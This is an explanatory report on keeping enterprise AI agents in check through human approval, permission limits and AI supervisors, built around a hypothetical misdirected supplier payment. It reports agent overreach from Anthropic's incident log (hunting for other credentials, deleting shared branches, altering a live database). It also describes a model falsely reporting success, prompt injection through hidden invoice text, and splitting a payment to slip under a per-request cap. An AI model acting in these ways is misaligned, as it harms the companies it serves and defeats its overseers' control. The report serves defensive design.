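# Human approval, permission limits and AI supervisors for AI agents in enterprise systems

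## AI agents in company systems and three places to check them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, an AI trained to produce text, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling other software. A chatbot can explain how to pay an invoice, while an agent can look up the invoice, find the supplier's bank details and send the money. Companies now let agents act in the systems that hold their payments, customer records, source code and servers, where a wrong action does more harm than a wrong answer. There are three main designs for keeping agents in check: a person approves an action before it runs, ordinary software limits the agent to permitted actions, or a second AI model reviews what the first one proposes.

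### From an instruction to a payment

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an accounts-payable agent, which pays suppliers' bills. An employee types "pay the outstanding Northwind invoice". The supplier file lists both Northwind Ltd and Northwind Logistics Ltd. The outstanding invoice, for $48,000, is from Northwind Logistics.

The software company Red Hat describes an agent's work as a cycle of perceiving, deciding, acting and taking in feedback. The model receives the employee's instruction and a list of tools it may use. It requests a search of the supplier file, which returns two names, and picks Northwind Ltd because that name is closer to what the employee typed. It then produces a tool call, a structured request to other software, in this case to create a payment of $48,000 to Northwind Ltd. No money moves until the company's payment service receives the request, confirms that the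 agent holds valid credentials and instructs the bank. The payment is a side effect, meaning a change that a tool call makes outside the agent.

All three designs depend on keeping the request for an action separate from its execution. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) bases its general plan for such systems on this separation. One component decides that an action should happen, and another authorises and performs it. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues tried out the plan by building an agent that analyses investment portfolios and submits trades. Its model only selects the next step, and conventional software decides whether a trade goes through.

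### Where each check sits

With human approval, the agent pauses before executing a tool call, and a clerk sees the payee and the amount on a screen. If the clerk opens the invoice, the mismatch is plain and the payment stops. But if this is the sixtieth request of the morning, the clerk may press "approve" without looking, a tendency usually called approval fatigue.

Under bounded autonomy, the agent acts without asking anyone, within limits that software outside the model enforces. For example, the payment service could refuse any agent payment above $10,000, or any payment to a bank account other than the one on the invoice. Either rule would stop the error, but requiring the payee to be an approved supplier would not, because both Northwinds are approved. Some limits apply to the place where the agent runs. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and commands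 the agent can use.

An AI supervisor is a separate model that reads the proposed action and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person for a decision. In the Northwind case, it might flag that the employee never said which Northwind to pay. If the company lets it read only the instruction and the tool call, the supervisor has no evidence that a second Northwind exists, though it could still treat the agent's choice of payee as a guess.

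### Four reasons an agent may do harm

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an AI supervisor for its coding agent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The account draws on an internal log of incidents and lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeager help, in which the agent understands the goal but takes initiative that the user would not have approved. One agent in the log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Others deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. This is generally called overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, even if it was meant to help. Anthropic's engineers find it tricky to catch because the agent's reasoning doesn't look hostile.

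In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent is wrong about the facts. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a private test copy and so misjudge how far the damage will spread. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other content that the agent reads, to redirect it from the user's task. An invoice could contain invisible instructions to use a new bank account. The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own.

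Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see misaligned models in practice, though it tests for misalignment in every model it releases. Its engineers tuned their AI supervisor to catch overeager help and honest mistakes because they had specific examples of both from internal testing.

The Northwind payment is hard to place on the list because the tool call would be the same whether the accounts-payable agent made an honest mistake or overreached. It made an honest mistake if it believed that Northwind Ltd had sent the invoice, but it overreached if it saw two candidates and guessed when it could have asked. Anthropic's log records a similar case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

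Anthropic sees this as a reason to check actions, since blocking an action works whatever caused it. That seems right, but a check needs different information depending on the cause. Comparing the payee's bank account with the one on the invoice catches an accidental mix-up between two suppliers. It doesn't help if an attacker has changed the account on the invoice, because the two will then match. A $10,000 limit applies in both cases, but it also blocks every legitimate payment above that amount.

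Anthropic's incidents come from software work, where version control lets people inspect and reverse many bad edits. All four causes could also arise in a finance department, but a log of coding sessions cannot show how often each one occurs there.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human oversight borrow the image of a loop from control engineering. In such a loop, a machine senses its surroundings, a controller decides, a motor acts, and the sensors pick up the result. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) identify a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-authors as perhaps one of the earliest to include a human operator in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase "in the loop" back to at least 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

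The familiar three-way version owes much to the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. In the case of the Northwind payment, an agent with a human in the loop can't pay until the clerk approves. With a human on the loop, the agent pays at five o'clock unless someone cancels the payment. With the human out of the loop, it pays without anyone watching.

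Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that having a person in the loop differs in kind from having a person on the loop. A person in the loop is needed for the process to produce a decision, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The two are one step apart on an influential ten-level scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to object. A payment therefore goes out while the clerk is at lunch if the clerk is only on the loop, whereas it would wait for a clerk in the loop.

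Baum and Laux also include people who set limits before the agent runs and revise them based on what it does. They call this anticipatory oversight and class it as a form of being on the loop, because individual payments can go ahead without anyone acting. The human part of bounded autonomy fits this category.

Whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on which task the loop covers. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Department of Defense to drop these terms, uses the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but only on it if the loop means controlling speed and following distance. Similarly, if a manager in a finance department vets each new supplier and an agent then pays that supplier's bills on its own, a human is in the loop for adding suppliers but absent from the loop for paying them.

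Newer phrases add to the confusion. Red Hat's scheme has ten positions, including before, behind, around and above the loop. It defines a human "over the loop" as someone who can veto the AI's actions, whereas *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a specification for connecting models to tools, blurs the distinction between in and on the loop. It lets the model choose which tool to call and recommends that there always be a human in the loop who can deny the call. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a person who can deny a call but need not approve it is on the loop.

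The phrase "human in the loop" is unclear partly because it comes from several traditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) distinguish three in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: in aviation, the human prevents accidents; in weapons, the human authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, human feedback improves the model. An agent's user may now have to do all three while also doing their own work. Wilson and colleagues object that the phrase alone makes a system seem safe without explaining what the human does or whether it helps.

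Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is still the default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. Asking what happens if the person does nothing is usually enough to tell which of the two a product offers.

### Two meanings of "supervisor"

Vendors use "supervisor" for two kinds of software. Databricks' *Use Supervisor Agent to create a coordinated multi-agent system* describes an agent that divides a task among up to 50 other agents and tools and combines their results. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* also uses the term for an agent with collaborator agents under it. "Orchestrator" is a clearer name for such an agent, because it assigns work and need not check whether anyone authorised that work.

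Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, uses "supervisor" to mean a reviewer. Its *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents* describes supervisors that audit an agent's every action and response. On high-risk topics, they can intercept a response, escalate the matter or end the conversation. From here on, "AI supervisor" has only this second meaning.

An orchestrator can introduce the error. Suppose it reads an employee's instruction, wrongly settles on Northwind Ltd as the payee and tells a payments agent to send that firm $48,000. The payments agent follows the instruction. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem because the second agent receives the orchestrator's order where a user's request would normally appear, so the task looks fully authorised. Their AI supervisor therefore also checks the handover, when it can still compare the order with what the human asked for. A buyer who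 mistakes an orchestrator for a reviewer may believe there is a check when there is none.

### Mixed systems and the points in dispute

Few companies have to choose a single design. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, reports that most production systems include points where a person can step in, and that operators can set the agent's freedom for each task and tool. In Yu and colleagues' trading prototype, software checks each submitted trade against the fund's limits and clears the ones that comply. If a trade breaks a limit and the user requests an override, a second person who holds the right entitlement and did not submit the trade must approve it. The prototype records cleared trades but sends no real orders. Quarkus' *Human-in-the-Loop Pattern*, a programming tutorial set in a fictional car-rental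 firm, lets agents decide what to do with cheap vehicles but requires human approval for any worth more than $15,000. The system treats a request as refused if nobody answers within five minutes.

Advocates of the three designs still disagree about which check companies should rely on most, starting with how many unwanted actions each one stops. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Both rates matter, because a check that refused every payment would have a miss rate of zero but be useless. Human reviewers may know things about Northwind that nobody wrote into a rule or showed to a model, but they also get tired.

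Checks also delay the agent's work. A permission rule allows or blocks an action immediately and a second model takes a little longer to review it, but an employee may take an afternoon. When an agent makes hundreds of tool calls a day, these delays can frustrate a department.

Any reviewer, human or machine, also needs access to what it reviews, so an AI supervisor that reads invoices becomes another system that handles suppliers' bank details. Bounded autonomy may not require another reviewer with that access, but the agent still holds credentials that work within its limits.

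If the $48,000 does reach the wrong Northwind, someone has to answer for it. Human approval at least identifies the clerk who approved the payment, although that clerk may have had ten seconds and only some of the facts. Under the other two designs, responsibility has to be traced back to whoever set the payment limit or chose the reviewing model, perhaps months earlier.

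## The case for human approval of agent actions

Suppose the clerk in accounts payable remembers that the company stopped buying from Northwind Ltd two years ago, but the supplier file still lists the firm as approved. An approved-supplier rule would let the $48,000 payment through, and so would a second model that checked the payee against the file, but the clerk would stop it.

Employees know things that nobody wrote down, and they can refuse an action that the rules permit but that makes no sense. Unlike a payment limit, they can also answer for the decision afterwards. For these reasons, Cheng and Cheng (2026) argue in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* that people remain essential in finance, healthcare and other high-stakes work.

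Several governments took a similar position in 2026. Singapore published a framework for companies that deploy agents. It includes "making humans meaningfully accountable" by defining checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's actions, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example of the irreversible actions that require this approval. IMDA, which developed the framework, also wants companies to audit this oversight regularly, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. In May, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK listed in NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* issued their own advice. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they recommend human review or approval of high-impact actions where mistakes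 would have serious consequences. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, argues that the authorisation must also be verifiable.

These bodies ask for human approval of only some actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping, and that an agent with no review has unbounded autonomy. The case for human approval is strongest when the agent stops only for a few consequential actions and the reviewer has enough information to decide.

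### From the pause to the decision

The process starts with a trigger, a condition that sends a tool call to a person. Cheng and Cheng suggest triggers such as a large financial impact, an unfamiliar kind of case or a confidence score below some threshold. A confidence trigger could miss the Northwind error, because the agent may give a high confidence score to its conclusion that Northwind Ltd sent the invoice. A trigger based on the amount would catch it.

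AWS advises companies to write approval triggers in deterministic code, based on the type of action, the resource it affects and signals such as the time of day. A language model that has read an invoice shouldn't make the final decision on how risky the payment is, because hidden text in the invoice could lead the model to classify it as low-risk.

Once the trigger fires, the software has to stop the agent. In AWS Step Functions, a service that runs business processes one step at a time, the process sends a token for the request to a separate approval application and waits. The application shows the request to a reviewer and, when the reviewer answers, returns the token with a success or failure message. The application holds the credentials for restarting the process, so the reviewer never handles them.

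Human approval may take an entire afternoon, and the server may restart in the meantime. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a way to handle this on a platform that manages schedules, training and other operations for chain businesses. Every tool call passes through the ToolGateway, which halts any call it scores as medium or high risk. The task then enters a "pending approval" state, and the system saves a checkpoint to permanent storage with the task's current phase, the agents taking part and their opinions so far. After a restart, the system rebuilds the task from the checkpoint alone. If the request existed only in memory, a restart could lose it, or the agent might begin again and propose a different action from the one awaiting approval.

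Pan and Hou show a live task waiting in this state, but they didn't measure how much human confirmation contributed. In their tests on 537 real tasks, they removed the AI reviewer, the AI verifier and the repair agent one at a time, but they never removed human confirmation alone.

An agent can shut down while it waits for human approval. AWS's AgentCore, a service for running agents, ends a session after 15 minutes without a reply to its health checks, so the code that waits for a reviewer has to run separately from the code that answers those checks.

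AWS recommends that the system save the agent's proposed action, its reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences before notifying anyone. The reviewer should see this material on the same login-protected screen as the approve and deny buttons, with the key facts easy to find without searching raw logs. The system then logs the reviewer's identity, the decision, and the times of the request and response.

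Cheng and Cheng describe two ways for the agent to learn the outcome. It can query the approval service at intervals until there is an answer (polling), or give the service an address to send the answer to (a callback). Polling works on a laptop or a closed network that accepts no incoming connections, while a callback avoids the repeated queries. With either method, a resumed task might run the same step twice, and so send $48,000 twice on one approval. Pan and Hou's gateway prevents this with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognise a repeated call.

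If nobody answers an approval request, an agent without a time limit waits forever. AWS recommends setting a limit, after which the system can notify a second reviewer, escalate to a manager or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. The Quarkus tutorial's five-minute rule blocks by default. Blocking works well for a supplier payment, where the result is a late payment, but less well for an agent trying to restore a failed server, because the outage continues while the request waits.

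### What exactly the person has approved

A clerk who presses "approve" agrees to pay a specific amount to a specific supplier. If the system records only that the clerk approved "create payment", the agent could change the bank account before running the call, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, and the approval would still be valid.

To prevent this, the approval should cover the exact tool and arguments. One method is to compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the whole tool call, and store it with the clerk's decision. The payment service computes the fingerprint again just before it executes the call. If one digit of the account number has changed, the two codes differ and the agent has to ask for approval again.

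An approval should also expire, because the facts it was based on can change. If the clerk approves a payment at ten in the morning, by evening a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand or the supplier may have reported a fraud. How long an approval lasts should depend on how quickly the relevant facts change. Approval for a payment could last an hour, and it should end sooner if the agent uses it.

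Some approvals need to last longer to be useful. AWS allows "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching actions go ahead. For example, a clerk might approve monthly rent payments to one landlord's account, up to a fixed amount. AWS advises companies to tie each grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and to be able to revoke it. High-risk actions should be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS also advises against grants as broad as "all supplier payments", which would take the clerk out of the process.

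A dry run shows what a tool call would do without executing it, which makes the action easier for a reviewer to judge. Pan and Hou built dry runs into their tools so that an AI reviewer could assess the outcome before execution, but a person could use the same preview. For the Northwind payment, it might show $48,000 leaving the bank, no open invoice from Northwind Ltd to match it, and the Northwind Logistics invoice still unpaid. A reviewer is much less likely to overlook those problems than a slightly wrong name. The preview can go out of date, so it should expire along with the approval.

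### Amazon Bedrock's two forms of approval

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications, offered developers two ways to have a person confirm an agent's action before it is carried out. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates both with an assistant that books employees' time off.

User confirmation, an AWS feature, lets developers mark the functions that need a person's consent. For example, an agent can look up an employee's leave balance freely, but before booking leave it returns the function's name and parameters with a unique identifier, and the employee confirms or denies the request. If the employee confirms, the agent makes the call. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents the feature as a defence against prompt injection.

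With return of control, the agent prepares the call and hands it to the application, which carries it out. The employee can edit the request before it runs. In AWS's example, an employee sees that the requested leave starts on a Sunday and changes the date on a form. Return of control gives developers more to build, and it applies to a whole group of actions.

Editing a request after the agent has checked it also makes that check out of date. In AWS's example, the agent compares a request for three days with the employee's balance of five, and the employee then changes the three to 100. The application therefore has to check the new number itself.

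AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* points new customers to AgentCore, where a developer can define a tool that pauses the agent and passes its request to the application's own code. AWS describes this as equivalent to the return of control feature in Bedrock Agents.

Both original forms work best when the application's user is also the approver. AWS recommends the Step Functions method for a separate reviewer, such as a clerk who checks other employees' payments. This difference matters in the Northwind case.

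### What the clerk has to see

If the accounts-payable agent used user confirmation, it would show the employee who typed the instruction a screen with a payment of $48,000 to Northwind Ltd. The payment would look correct because the employee wanted to pay Northwind and recognises the amount. The screen would show the agent's conclusion but none of the evidence against it. AWS warns that showing a reviewer only the proposed action turns the review into a formality.

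To notice the error, the reviewer needs to see the original invoice, with the sender's full name and bank account, next to the record of the proposed payee. Knowing that the search returned two Northwinds and that the agent chose the name closest to the instruction would also help. The software can highlight that the bank accounts differ, and the reviewer must then work out why.

In Cheng and Cheng's design, the approval service can receive this evidence from the agent or fetch it from the company's systems. The source matters because an agent that has mixed up the two firms might describe the document as "invoice from Northwind Ltd", giving the clerk a consistent but false account. A service that fetched the invoice itself would show the mismatch, but it would need access to supplier invoices.

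Human approvers can also check information outside the system. If a fraudster had changed the bank account on both the invoice and the supplier file, a suspicious clerk could still phone the supplier on a number from an old contract. This may be the strongest argument for human approval, but it only applies if the clerk has the time and a reason to be suspicious.

### One action, a batch, a plan or a result

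Approving each payment separately gives the clerk the most detail and the most interruptions. With batch approval, the clerk reviews a list of perhaps 60 payments every morning. The list makes some errors easier to find, such as two payments for the same invoice or a payment to a supplier that the company hasn't paid in two years. But one wrong payee can be easy to miss among 59 correct ones. The approval has to cover the exact list, so that the agent can't add a payment afterwards.

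A person can also approve a plan before the agent starts. The plan for the Northwind task might be to find the invoice, find the supplier and make the payment. The clerk would probably accept it, because the agent hasn't yet chosen the wrong supplier. Pan and Hou require their agents to state their assumptions in a plan. If the agent had already searched the supplier file, the clerk could correct a line in the plan such as "Northwind means Northwind Ltd".

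Reviewing a finished result works well when the result hasn't taken effect yet. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, applies this idea to Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. Where possible, an agent submits its changes as pull requests, proposed edits that someone can review before they go live. Pull requests also leave a record of each change and a way to undo it. One sample policy blocks agents from deleting running applications directly, with an instruction to open a pull request instead. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements of how well it resists attacks.

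The equivalent in a finance department is a payment file that the agent prepares and a clerk releases to the bank. The clerk can check the finished file while the money is still in the company's account. After the bank sends the money, a review can only help to recover it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. If the user confirms only at the end, an early error can spread through the later steps and force them to start over. For the Northwind payment, the most useful time to ask for approval is just after the agent picks a supplier, before it prepares anything else.

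### Approval inside each agent or as a shared service

A company with one agent can write the approval step into that agent's code. Cheng and Cheng argue that doing this for twenty agents leads to duplicated code and inconsistent rules. One team might require approval above $5,000 and another above $50,000, and the records of who approved what would be kept in twenty places.

One proposal is a separate service that all the agents share. The company centrally sets when a person must step in, who that person is, what kind of response they give and how the request reaches them. For a large payment, the service could look up the current manager in the reporting line, ask for approval or rejection, and send the request by Slack if it is urgent or by email if it can wait. Because the service looks up the manager at the time of the request, a reorganisation doesn't require changes to every agent.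 The service can also answer automatically if the conditions for involving a person aren't met, and it labels each answer as human or automated.

Cheng and Cheng compare this to earlier changes in business software, such as the move of data into separate databases in the 1970s. The analogy is reasonable, but they don't test their service against approval steps inside individual agents. With a shared service, one outage would hold up every agent's approvals, and one badly chosen threshold would affect them all.

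*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) puts the approval rule in a central policy engine. The engine evaluates the agent's request against the company's policies and returns a decision and a set of obligations. For the Northwind payment, the decision could be "permit" and the obligations could include "obtain a manager's approval first". AWS describes a similar arrangement for processing claims. The agent gathers evidence and drafts a decision, and a policy outside the agent determines whether a person must approve the final action.

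A shared service is of little use if an agent can skip it. In Cheng and Cheng's design, the agent calls the service when a decision meets the conditions, so a faulty agent might fail to call. Pan and Hou's gateway avoids this problem because every tool call has to pass through it. The safest arrangement seems to combine a gateway that intercepts tool calls with a shared service that finds the right person to ask.

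### How software practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues studied how people who work with agents handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Thirteen of the interviewees worked at companies with more than 500 employees, and twelve used Claude Code.

The answers support part of the case for human approval. About 67% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 64% looked more closely at unexpected requests. A list of permitted actions can't account for whether a request fits the task or is unexpected. Respondents also considered the possible damage. About 77% paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, while 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Interviewees cared whether they could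 undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts include this information.

Respondents' attention to approval requests was less reliable. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third that they skimmed them, and a fifth that they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything". Although 73% believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, 63% sometimes doubted the agents' reports of their actions.

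These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media. They don't show how often the decisions were right. The setting also differs from accounts payable. Developers usually approve steps in a task they assigned, whereas a clerk may be checking someone else's request and have no easy way to recall the money.

A refusal also needs a clear scope, as one interviewee's experience with OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows. The interviewee refused several of the agent's requests while debugging. It eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. If the clerk rejects the payment to Northwind Ltd, the agent shouldn't be free to send the same money in two smaller payments.

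The study also casts doubt on one proposed benefit of a shared approval service. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the company may be able to automate them. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. Their warning seems right if the service records only clicks, because the log would not distinguish careful approvals from careless ones. Recording whether the clerk opened the invoice would provide better evidence of care.

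Half of the respondents already set limits on their agents before work begins. One wanted to restrict agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time.

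## The case for limits enforced by permissions

The $10,000 cap on agent payments blocks the $48,000 payment to Northwind Ltd whether it is the first request of the morning or the sixtieth. The agent may attach a persuasive note saying the payment is urgent, but the note has no effect because the payment service only checks the amount against the cap.

That consistency is the main argument for bounded autonomy. Podala Narasimha designs controls for Kubernetes on the assumption that an attacker already chooses every tool call the agent makes. Better instructions and training make harm less likely, but on this view only limits outside the model guarantee anything. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) reaches a similar position by considering ordinary mistakes, such as when models confuse records with similar names or invent missing details. A company has little control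 over how a model reasons, but it can decide what its software does with the result.

Rule checks also take very little time. Fatmi (2026, *Faramesh*) measured an authorisation layer that sits between agents and their tools. On one Apple M1 workstation with 256 policies loaded, half of the decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less, and 95% took 9.61 milliseconds or less. Fatmi was testing his own system, and a company network would add delay. But even if every decision took a hundred times as long, 95% would still take under a second.

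Faramesh also fails closed, meaning it blocks an action when the check itself breaks down. It denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests with a timeout or an active kill switch.

A limit does little if the agent can bypass it. In Faramesh, a tool runs only when it receives a signed authorisation tied to that exact request, and Fatmi reports that all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. The paper also reports 99.93% coverage in normal running, which by its definition means that about seven executions in every 10,000 attempts lacked a valid authorisation. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose.

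### From a request to a payment

Sohail and Haider built the Bounded Autonomy Layer (BAL), software that sits between a language model and a business application. They deployed it in an application that many companies share for managing clients and operations. As in Yu and colleagues' trading prototype, the model only proposes an action, and conventional software decides whether to carry it out.

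BAL describes everything the agent may do in action contracts. An action contract is a structured description of a single operation: its inputs, who may perform it, what the software must check and which function does the work. Sohail and Haider's examples create and update client records. A contract for the Northwind payment, following the same pattern, could look like this:

| Part of the contract | Content |
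|---|---|
| Name and description | "Pay supplier invoice": pay one open invoice in full |
| Inputs | An invoice number or a search term for the supplier; the amount; the payee's bank account |
| Permission | The employee who gave the instruction may create payments |
| Validation | The invoice is open, the amount equals the balance due, and the bank account matches the one on the invoice |
| Several suppliers match | Return their full names and open invoices, and pay nobody |
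| Execution | Call the company's existing payment service |
| Message on success | Payment reference, the payee's full name and the amount |
| Message on failure | An error code and the field that caused the problem |

A stricter contract would let the agent supply only an invoice number, and the software would look up the payee and the amount. The agent could still choose the wrong invoice, but it could no longer pair the right invoice with the wrong company.

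An operator must publish each contract in a list called a manifest before the model can see that contract. The model therefore can't select an action that has been written but not yet published. BAL keeps earlier versions of the manifest, so the operator can roll back a change.

BAL then removes every action that the current user isn't allowed to perform. For example, an employee who may read invoices but not pay them gets an agent with no payment action, so hidden text in an invoice can't make the agent pay. In one test, a user with a restricted role saw only three of the six actions in the manifest. When that user asked for a new client record, the assistant replied that it didn't have that capability, and no request reached the application. If a permission check produces an error, BAL hides the action. An early version calculated permissions only at login and missed later changes, so BAL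 now recalculates them whenever the user's role or workspace changes.

BAL then validates the action before it has any side effects. It checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same rules that the application applies when a person fills in a form. Sharing these rules prevents the model from being given one description of a valid payment while the software enforces another. If a check fails, BAL returns a specific error. For example, it may list the missing fields so that the model can ask the user for them.

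Some limits restrict where an action takes effect. A workspace is a separate area within one customer company's part of shared software. BAL takes the workspace from the page the user has open, never from the model's text. The server then confirms that the user belongs to that workspace, and the database software restricts every read and write to it. If two subsidiaries share a payment system, an agent working for one can't pay a bill from the other's account.

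For sensitive or multi-step work, BAL holds the planned actions and shows them to the user, who can confirm them, remove one or cancel them all. The confirmation applies only to the conversation that produced the plan. Because BAL combines human approval with software limits, its results don't measure the software limits alone.

Finally, the application executes the action through its own services. The model has no direct connection to the database. Its request passes through the same functions and authorisation checks as a user's click, so the application's existing protections still apply.

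### A trial with the layers on and off

Sohail and Haider tested BAL on 25 scenarios in seven families. They ran each scenario once with every layer active and once with the permission filter, validation and confirmation switched off. They chose GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, partly because a weak model is a harder test of the limits. They filled the test system with awkward data, including three clients called John.

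| Type of request | Example | Completed safely, layers on | Completed safely, layers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action the user may not take | A restricted user asks to delete a client | 100% | 100% |
| Incomplete request | "Create a client named John", with no other details | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguous record | "Update John's phone number" | 75% | 0% |
| Sensitive multi-step work | Create a client, then an invoice for them | 67% | 0% |
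| Record in another workspace | Update yesterday's client, who is in workspace B | 100% | 100% |
| Routine request | Create a follow-up task for next Friday | 100% | 83% |
| Unpublished action | Use an action missing from the manifest | 100% | 100% |

A forbidden request counts as a success if it has no effect. With the layers on, the system succeeded on 23 of the 25 tasks and made no unsafe changes. One failure came from an unresolved ambiguity and the other was an unfinished multi-step task, but neither altered any data.

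With the layers off, it completed 17 tasks and changed the wrong record twice. In one case it attached a note to the wrong client. In the other it applied new details to the wrong person, and the model reported success.

The application's own authorisation stayed on in the second condition, because switching it off would have meant giving the model direct access to the database. It caught three unauthorised actions that BAL's permission filter would have hidden. The comparison therefore shows what BAL added to an application that already had decent controls. For forbidden requests and requests involving other workspaces, BAL made the messages clearer but did not improve safety.

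As Sohail and Haider expected, the layers slowed the system down, from about 4.5 to 6 seconds per routine action, but the system also completed more tasks. When a user asked for a client record for "Acme" without giving an email address or phone number, validation identified the missing fields and the assistant asked for them. Without validation, the model received only "Failed to create client" and guessed twice before it succeeded. Every multi-step workflow failed when confirmation was automatic, apparently because the model sent all its actions in quick succession. Sohail and Haider conclude that confirmation usefully paces such work, but the failures could equally be a quirk of an application designed around the pause for confirmation.

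They also report that BAL was 13.5 times as fast as manual work, taking 6 seconds per action compared with 81. The comparison covers only routine requests, which seldom need the questions and confirmations that slow down the other families. Nobody timed employees on these tasks, so the 81 seconds comes from industry figures for entering customer data. The results also assume that manual work completes all 25 tasks without errors, although employees can make mistakes such as picking the wrong John.

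The trial also covers only one application with six action contracts, and each scenario ran once per condition. Sohail and Haider argue that repetition would add nothing for the permission filter, because code that hides an action will hide it every time. That is fair for the filter and for workspace limits, which each worked in all three relevant cases, but not for ambiguous records, where the result depends on what the model sends. Sohail and Haider also switched the three layers off together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They leave that test to later work. A stronger model might ask which John the user meant without any prompting, which could shrink the gap between the two conditions.

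### Policy engines and rule languages

An action contract belongs to one application, so a company with many agents may prefer a central policy engine, like the one Raghav and colleagues use for approval rules. AWS made such a service generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the engine checks requests at a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's code, and logs every decision.

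Companies can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that a request goes ahead only if a "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. An engine with no rules therefore denies every request. For the accounts-payable agent, a company could permit payments below $10,000 when someone in the finance team gives the instruction, and forbid any payment to a supplier whose account details changed within the past week. The forbid rule would still block those payments if a colleague later added a broader permit rule.

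Cedar evaluates one request at a time. InfoQ (2026) reports that the same request always gets the same result, which helps auditors but prevents Cedar from describing a sequence of requests. An agent with a $10,000 limit could send the $48,000 as five payments of $9,600, and Cedar would allow each one.

Dogwood, a newer language that the AWS service also supports, adds conditions based on earlier events in a session. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists rules that require an approval before an action, limit how often an action runs or keep a running total under a threshold. A limit on the running total would block the second $9,600 payment. But these rules cover only the current session, so counts and totals restart at zero when an agent opens a new one. A company that wants a daily limit across sessions should also enforce it in the payment service.

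In one of its examples, AWS permits a transfer only if the agent looked up the destination account within the past hour. This blocks a transfer to an account number that the model invented or copied from a fraudulent email. A similar rule for suppliers would not stop the Northwind error, because the agent found Northwind Ltd in the supplier file before trying to pay it.

Fixed rules suit an agent with one job. A general assistant is harder to confine, because sending an email is normal when the task is to write to someone but suspicious when the task is to summarise an inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write new rules for each task and uses ordinary software to enforce them.

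Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the inputs meet certain conditions. The software checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The model drafts the initial rules from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside content that an attacker might control. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the rules, and an injected instruction could do damage at that stage.

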